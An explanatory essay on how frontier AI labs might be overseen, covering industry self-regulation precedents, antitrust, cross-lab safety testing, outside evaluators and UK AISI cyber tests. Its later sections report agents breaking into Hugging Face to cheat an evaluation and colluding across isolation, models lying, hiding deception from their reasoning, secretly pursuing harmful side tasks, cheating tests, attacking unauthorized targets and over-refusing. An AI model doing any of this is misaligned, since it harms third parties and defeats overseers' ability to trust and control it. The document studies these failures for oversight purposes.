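In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor cooling fault. The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because every operator's future depended on the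 worst-run plant in the country.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and engineers and managers on loan from other operators, and it spends about two weeks watching the crews, reading records and questioning managers. The plant gets a list of faults to fix and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, partly so that plant staff will talk openly about mistakes. But the chief executives learn each other's grades at a yearly meeting, and Rees describes the embarrassment of getting a bad grade in front of their peers as one of INPO's main sources of influence.

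A bad grade also costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so an operator that left INPO would have to find other insurance, which federal rules require for running a reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the nuclear industry's self-policing. It licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can close one. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-inspection body, had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix it. Its criticism had much more effect after the shutdown, when it told the company's board that senior management was to blame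 and the two top executives soon left.

INPO's overall effect is hard to measure. Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the late 1990s than in the early 1980s, but every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no outside group for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident.

INPO's founders also had an advantage that AI labs lack. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Pennsylvania could not win its customers by raising a false alarm. He did have good reason to look for real faults, because the next accident might close his own plant too. A lab that reviews a competitor's model, by contrast, gains from any delay to its release.

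Whether AI labs are hostages of each other in the same way depends on whom the public blames. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic after an accident, as Sacks's argument implies, Anthropic benefits from the accident. The better market discipline works, the less reason labs have to inspect each other. But a disaster big enough to turn Congress against the whole industry would hurt every lab, so labs might cooperate to prevent one while ignoring each other's smaller faults.

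In the Live Science article, Akhil Bhardwaj recommends that labs evaluate each other's models before deployment. But he thinks private coordination works only inside a system of transparency, verification and public authority. Musk's plan includes peer inspectors but no government regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### A chemical code without inspectors

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American chemical industry association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care and promise to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with their neighbours. Members reported their own progress, nobody from outside checked the reports, and a member that did little faced no set penalty.

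*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with non-members, using the toxic emissions that federal law requires plants to report. The companies that joined tended to be larger and to pollute more than others in their line of business. After joining, they reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

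Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't show exactly what the same companies would have done if they hadn't. More encouragingly, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) also found that Responsible Care appeared to reduce accidents. The two findings are compatible because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop production, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. A code without penalties may help companies do what is already in their interest, but it gives them little reason to protect anyone else.

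A shared code for AI labs could fail in the same way, and it would also let a careless lab present itself as careful.

### Film and video-game ratings

Film and video-game ratings are a more encouraging comparison for Musk, because they have worked fairly well with little legal backing. Hollywood's trade association has run a ratings office since 1968, where a panel of parents watches each film. The video-game industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, while Congress was threatening to intervene. Studios and publishers pay to have their products rated, and cinemas and shops are supposed to turn away children who are too young.

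The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested whether shops and cinemas enforced age ratings by sending children aged 13 to 16, without their parents, to buy games and film tickets. In 2000, 85% of them bought a game rated M, for players of 17 and over, and 46% bought a ticket to an R-rated film. By 2012, those figures had fallen to 13% and 24%. The record industry only puts a warning label on explicit albums, and 47% of the children could still buy one in 2012.

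The FTC's surveys put pressure on shops because the agency published the results for large chains by name. Game publishers also needed a rating because console makers refuse unrated games. Fear of the courts doesn't explain the improvement in games, since the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children in 2011.

A survey like this is cheap and shows clearly whether shops obey the label, since a shop either sells the game to a 14-year-old or doesn't. For an AI model, the harder problem is getting the label right. The games board relies on publishers to disclose what is in a game, and in 2005 it had to change the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* after players unlocked a sex scene that the publisher had left hidden in the code. Rival labs with two weeks of access could also miss an ability that the developer had not mentioned or did not know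 about.

### The brokers' regulator

Hassabis takes his model from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that American brokerage firms fund and must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, examines firms, publishes disciplinary records and can fine or expel a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

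FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this may not be enough, because the public members can develop their own conflicts of interest, which it calls "composition drift".

A scandal in the 1990s showed why it matters who sits on a self-regulator's board. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. That kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The dealers had great influence over FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so and made it give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's history therefore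 supports having a strong supervisor as much as it supports self-regulation.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that labs give a new American standards body access to each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would design the tests in consultation with the labs at first, then later build its own and keep them secret.

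The labs would probably pay most of the body's costs. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and he told Axios that independent members should have a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He does not say who would appoint them. He would encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, but his essay includes no rule for publishing the body's own findings.

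A lab that refused would face no penalty at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The essay leaves open who would decide when to make the tests mandatory. FINRA doesn't have this problem because brokers have to join.

The voluntary phase would also be hard on a lab that took part alone, since 30 days is about 60% of the typical lead at the frontier. Hassabis hopes prestige will attract labs, since only the most capable models would qualify for testing. That might persuade a newcomer, but OpenAI has little need to prove that it is at the frontier.

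The Council on Foreign Relations article raises two further difficulties. A body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and its findings might be dangerous to publish. Industry money could also influence the definition of a safe model. The article therefore proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and that the labs pay only for shared testing equipment. This is sensible because setting the standards gives a funder more influence than running the tests.

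Hassabis's rivals mostly supported his plan, though Amodei preferred an FAA-like federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The article adds that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The essay led to the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that these talks had begun before the mid-September alarm. Her article describes no rules for funding, appointments or disclosure, and no penalty for a lab that stays out. She quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix what they find.

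### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is weaker than Hassabis's plan in most respects. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each promised four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists them:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
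- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its team and hire its auditor by 31 December, according to CNA (2026). They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day.

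Each lab hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced false reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The auditor's task is also narrow. It assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A lab with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as it intended.

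The accord improves on Musk's plan by covering training, so an auditor could in principle catch a problem like the Hugging Face break-in long before release. But the reports go to the lab's own board, and the accord sets no penalty for a lab that ignores them. The FTC can sue a company that deceives customers with a false promise, but it would struggle to prove a promise false if the company had said only that it "aimed" to hold a meeting.

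| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the checkers | What the public sees | What happens to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The operators | INPO, partly from other operators' staff | No grades | It has to find other insurance; the NRC can close an unsafe plant |
| Responsible Care, early years | The members | Nobody, as members reported on themselves | Emissions data that the law requires | No set penalty |
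| Film and game ratings | Studios and publishers | The industry's ratings offices | The rating | It loses access to many cinemas, shops or consoles |
| FINRA | The brokers | FINRA, whose board has a public majority | Disciplinary records | It can't deal with the public |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the labs | A board with an independent majority | Whatever labs choose to publish | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
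| White House Accord | Each lab | Each lab | No required audit report | No set penalty |

In the arrangements with the best record, a firm that refuses loses something it needs, such as insurance, a licence or shelf space. The accord imposes no such loss, and Hassabis's plan would do so only in its second stage.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

All these bodies involve cooperation between competitors, which American law restricts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. According to the legal site Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

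Labs can already share a good deal of safety information under antitrust law. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies were unlikely to violate antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could cover model faults, incident reports and defence methods. It describes discussions of capabilities, release dates, training budgets and the pace of development as legally riskier.

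Rival review would involve sharing both safety findings and commercially sensitive information. A report that a model helps users attack a power station is much like a report of a software flaw, but the reviewer also learns how capable the unreleased model is and roughly when it will launch. Labs could reduce the risk of sharing these details by keeping their reviewers apart from the people who plan products. Google could publish its own criticism of an OpenAI model without agreeing anything with other labs, but if Google, Meta and xAI jointly decided that the model must wait, they would look like a group of competitors blocking a product.

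An agreement to slow down is riskier still. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing safe harbours for joint research give only partial protection. A safety motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, so the labs could not easily defend a slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe, however good their evidence.

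Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They rely largely on the chief executives' public statements supporting Amodei. Agreeing with a rival's essay is weak evidence of a contract, but the case shows how quickly public talk about cooperation can lead to a lawsuit.

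### Whether the labs need an exemption

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. One reason for a waiver is that antitrust law is slow to apply even when it permits cooperation. Just Security describes researchers who find a weakness that probably affects other companies' models, but whose in-house lawyers can't clear them to contact their counterparts directly. The American Action Forum explains that the antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors as outdated. The agencies didn't open an inquiry into new ones until February 2026.

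OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no antitrust waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

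Other critics think an exemption would be dangerous. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs want to keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Their concern became more urgent in October, when *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

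The critics have good reason to oppose a broad antitrust exemption. Leading firms could use it to delay a cheaper competitor or to agree on terms unrelated to safety. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

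Rival review could probably proceed with only official guidance. A group of labs can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. According to ProMarket, the department issued several such letters during the pandemic to medical suppliers who wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter would not bind the department permanently or stop customers from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find official guidance persuasive.

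A body like FINRA might offer AI developers stronger protection from antitrust law if Congress created it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Such protection can also harm customers. Investors had paid fixed commissions for generations, and the commissions ended only when the SEC abolished them that year.

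## What rival labs and outside testers have found

Musk's plan assumes that a competitor will spot dangers the developer has missed. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this by running their own internal safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. Customers were already using all the models tested, so the tests played no part in deciding whether to release them.

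### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through an API, as reviewers would under Musk's plan, and both relaxed some of the external filters that normally block harmful requests. The results therefore describe the models without some of the protections that ordinary ChatGPT and Claude users would encounter.

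Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in invented situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude scored them, usually with the identity of the tested model hidden.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave simulated users detailed help with making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things, but less readily, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. On most tests, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, though in only about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

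All the models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions. At first they usually suggested getting help, but after a few turns they began to agree with the users. A test that scores one answer to one question would miss this. In November 2026, Anthropic was still warning about this weakness in safety testing, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

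In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models got perfect scores for keeping a password secret, but they did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they couldn't search the web. OpenAI's models answered more often, so they gave more correct answers but also more invented ones.

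OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, designed to get a model to break a promise, fake its results or lie about what it had done. It had developed almost all of them against its own smaller models, but it found almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's. Sonnet 4 and o3 misbehaved least.

### What a competitor added

Neither lab found a danger serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's main criticisms generally matched problems it was already working on. It found the tests outside its usual priorities more novel, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic had first noticed this behaviour in Claude, so it knew to look for it in OpenAI's models, and its tests showed that they occasionally did it too.

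OpenAI could also read Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic couldn't do with OpenAI's models. Plans to lie typically appeared explicitly in o3's reasoning, but Opus 4's often contained no such language even when the model went on to deceive. Developers may therefore miss deception if they rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch it.

But each company had built its testing tools for its own models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with software tools in about 6% of Anthropic's conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic gave them the tools in an unfamiliar format. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with Anthropic's testing tools.

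In one test, a model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own set-up, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps. A reviewer who trusted the raw scores would have underestimated the OpenAI models' ability to carry out harmful tasks secretly.

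OpenAI had the opposite problem because its automatic grader sometimes marked safe answers as failures, especially Claude's. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff decided that these errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that jailbreak test. A reviewer who had only a week to finish, or who had a reason to want a bad result, might have published the gap as a warning.

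Building a frontier model qualifies a lab to test a competitor's model, though less fully than Musk suggests. The lab knows what kinds of failure to look for, but it may still need weeks to learn how to bring out an unfamiliar model's best or worst behavior.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated each other fairly. Anthropic reported that one of OpenAI's models was often as good as its own or better, and OpenAI corrected mistakes that had made Claude look bad. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This is mildly encouraging, but neither company could have delayed the other's launch by exaggerating the problems it found.

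The two reports came out more than seven weeks after the last tests, which is about as long as a leading model typically stays in first place. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by then. Musk would give reviewers one or two weeks.

Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that Wojciech Zaremba called for more such tests. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, however, expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought labs could help more people by publishing their tests for others to run.

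### The contract they discussed in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information revealed the talks in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* gives the proposed terms, which came from one person who knew about them. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

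Accounts conflict on the outcome of the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic about testing each other's AI. The Information's source didn't make clear whether the companies had completed the deal, and neither company would comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but that claim comes from a podcast's summary of someone else's reporting. At most, the two labs agreed to test products that were already on sale to the public.

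The ban on keeping data shows how hard it would be to protect both the developer being tested and the reviewer. Anthropic's automated conversations in 2025 contained about 26,000 replies from the model under test, and a dishonest competitor could use such replies to train its own model. But if a reviewer deletes the replies, it can't easily prove that its warning is justified, and nobody else can check its work.

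Ehsan suggests that a lab might also refuse because plaintiffs could use a competitor's warning against it. A cautious lawyer could conclude that it's safer never to ask for one. The threat of lawsuits might therefore make warnings more effective but reviews less common, unless every lab has to take part.

### What the labs do share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, though not unreleased models. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

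The three companies have obvious reasons to cooperate on this, since copying hurts all of them and reporting a suspicious customer reveals little about a lab's next model. Rival review requires much more of a lab, which has to reveal its own weaknesses to companies that compete for the same customers.

### Criticism in public

Competitors can criticise a model after its release without an agreement. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety irresponsibly. He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor.

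The critics had a good case, because xAI had joined other labs at a summit in Seoul the year before in promising to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks could point out that the evidence was missing, but from outside he couldn't tell what the tests had found or whether xAI had run them properly.

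He also pointed to behaviour any user could see. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had noticed this and another fault after release, changed the model's instructions and published the details. In August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, it published a model card for Grok 4. Criticism from competitors may have contributed to these changes, but journalists and users were complaining too.

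Public criticism is quick and avoids the problem of early access, but it comes too late to prevent a release. Labs may also be selective about their targets. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Google had themselves released models before publishing the system cards for them.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents show how people have discovered serious failures. The table below covers known cases, not a representative sample, so it can't show how often each kind of observer would find a problem. Some of the dates come from accounts by OpenAI, Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and The Next Web.

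| Case | Who reported it first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 3 days after the attack ended; OpenAI linked it to its own agents 4 days later |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during safety tests that dated back to April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites during the summer | OpenAI, in late September | Weeks or months |
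| An unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, in a simulation | UK AISI, on 28 September | 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model |

No competitor was the first to report any of these cases, but competitors had no access to the systems involved, so this is weak evidence at most against using them as reviewers. The developers were not necessarily careless in every case either, since a company may need time to investigate before speaking publicly.

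The real number of incidents could be much higher. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California still has to prove its case, but if the figure is even roughly right, the public knew about only a small share of OpenAI's incidents.

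Hugging Face was the victim of the best-known failure, a break-in that it disclosed publicly before OpenAI knew its own agents were probably responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July that OpenAI at first said the models had broken in to cheat on an internal evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the fuller picture did not come from METR alone. But METR could test and refine OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives because it had access to their records, which a competitor using the finished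 model through an API would not have seen.

Outside testing can also cause accidents. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test set-ups by the same outside firm, Irregular. Under Musk's plan, several more companies would run dangerous tests on each new model, perhaps in a hurry, and each could make a similar mistake.

However, the Irregular case supports part of what Musk wants. If one lab discovers that a supplier's tests are unsafe, it could use a regular call between labs to warn the supplier's other customers at once. The labs could do this without giving each other access to any model.

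### What outside evaluators can now see

For years, evaluators such as METR worked with the labs on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis" (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). In September 2026, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators desks and badges at Anthropic, and access to its training and safety procedures. OpenAI then said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

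By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro describes their work:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can examine some unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
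- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of unfinished models, and can question OpenAI's engineers. This access could let them find a problem months before release, or one that affects only the company's internal deployment. OpenAI seems very unlikely to show Google any of this.

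Competition doesn't seem to be the main reason for OpenAI's new openness. The company linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, and it announced them shortly after California sued. OpenAI had also promised to match Anthropic's offer, so competition may have helped, but the government was also pressing for openness.

### What they can publish

An evaluator that finds a danger can warn the public only if the lab allows it to publish. In September Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish their key findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI soon said much the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over publication to protect their trade secrets.

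Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites two people who knew about the talks as saying that the labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The labs also worried that evaluators who worked inside one company might carry its secrets to another. Ideas under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

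Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and the evaluators can say if it has made large cuts.

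OpenAI's arrangement is better than a right of approval, because readers at least learn that something is missing. But they can't tell whether the missing passage describes a trade secret or a danger that would embarrass the company. A third party, such as a government agency with security clearance, could read the full report and say whether the cuts were reasonable.

Barring evaluators from working with more than one lab would protect secrets but have serious drawbacks. Evaluators could no longer compare labs and identify which one takes fewer precautions than the rest. They would also have more to lose if their only lab ended the contract.

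### How independent they are

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays Faculty and admitted in the same announcement that this isn't how evaluation should work. Gujarat's auditors had the same conflict of interest before the reform.

Evaluators that don't rely on fees can still have close ties to the labs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Sacks complains about METR's links to Anthropic. Apollo helped OpenAI design the 13 scenarios it used in the 2025 exercise, and will now judge whether OpenAI could detect similar behaviour. Few people can do this work well, and many of them have worked at or with a lab. A rule against any past connection would leave few qualified evaluators, so it would be more realistic to require them to disclose their ties and to have another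 team repeat the most important tests.

Such ties are a reason for suspicion but don't prove bias. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan still ranked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, with a 94.3% chance that an attack would succeed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports these figures and says that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and has the final say over its conclusions.

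Gray Swan also measured how often models cheat by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If OpenAI had published those numbers, Google and xAI could have dismissed them as marketing. A competitor could also mislead people with accurate results by publishing only the tests on which its models did well. OpenAI could publish the cheating test, while Google could publish the test of hidden instructions, on which another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result, at 2.3%.

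### Whether a rival is the better tester

A competitor's main advantages are that it has experience and doesn't depend on the developer's money. It can pay for a large team and a lot of computing power, while a small nonprofit may have neither. It has also seen frontier models fail in ways that nobody has published.

Adding more labs helps less, though, if they all run similar tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. If a lab runs the right test 100 times, which is how often OpenAI ran each of its 13 scenarios, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Ten labs that each ran the test 300 times would do no better than one lab that ran it 3,000 times. Extra labs are valuable when they think of situations that the developer hasn't, as Anthropic did in 2025.

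Competitors also won't always want to raise false alarms about each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are bitter rivals, but Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that in the summer of 2026 both were lobbying for lagging competitors, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, to face the same government requirements. Two leaders with a common interest might go easy on each other and be strict with everyone else.

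A third-party evaluator has less to gain than a rival lab from delaying a release, can see more of what happens inside the lab it evaluates, and has no competing model to improve with what it learns. But the lab can pressure it more easily, because the lab controls its access and sometimes its income. Evaluators that a lab can't choose or dismiss would probably be better inspectors than rival labs for most purposes, but no lab had offered such an arrangement by November 2026.

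Independent evaluators could still use competitors' knowledge. A lab can write down a test that caught a fault in its own model and give it to an independent team, which then runs it on every lab's unreleased models. The competitor never gets access to those models, so it can't copy them or time a launch around them, and it can't exaggerate the result. The evaluators would have to keep the test secret from the developer whose model they are testing. This would provide much of what Musk wants from competitors, but neither the competitor nor the evaluators could make a developer act on the result.

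## What governments have been able to judge

An outside evaluator can't make a developer act on a warning, but a government can if the law allows it. Musk's plan keeps officials out until the last moment because he doubts they have the technical expertise to judge a model. Officials might be unable to measure what a model can do, decide whether the risk is acceptable, or act in time. In 2026 the British and American governments did better at measuring models than at deciding what to do about them.

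### Testing what a model can do

UK AISI has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. It was therefore useful that UK AISI, which has nothing to sell, also tested the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the simpler of which requires a model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

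A real attack combines many such skills, so AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but did not conclude that it could defeat good security.

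OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But a release decision depends less on which model is slightly better than on whether either can complete the attack at all, and AISI's tests showed that both can.

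AISI has been less good at predicting progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would multiply by 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by 5.9 at the second. A regulator that relied on the first estimate would soon have found its tests too easy.

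### Testing what a model does unasked

AISI also tests whether models attack targets they were not told to attack. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to all of Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real network, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains.

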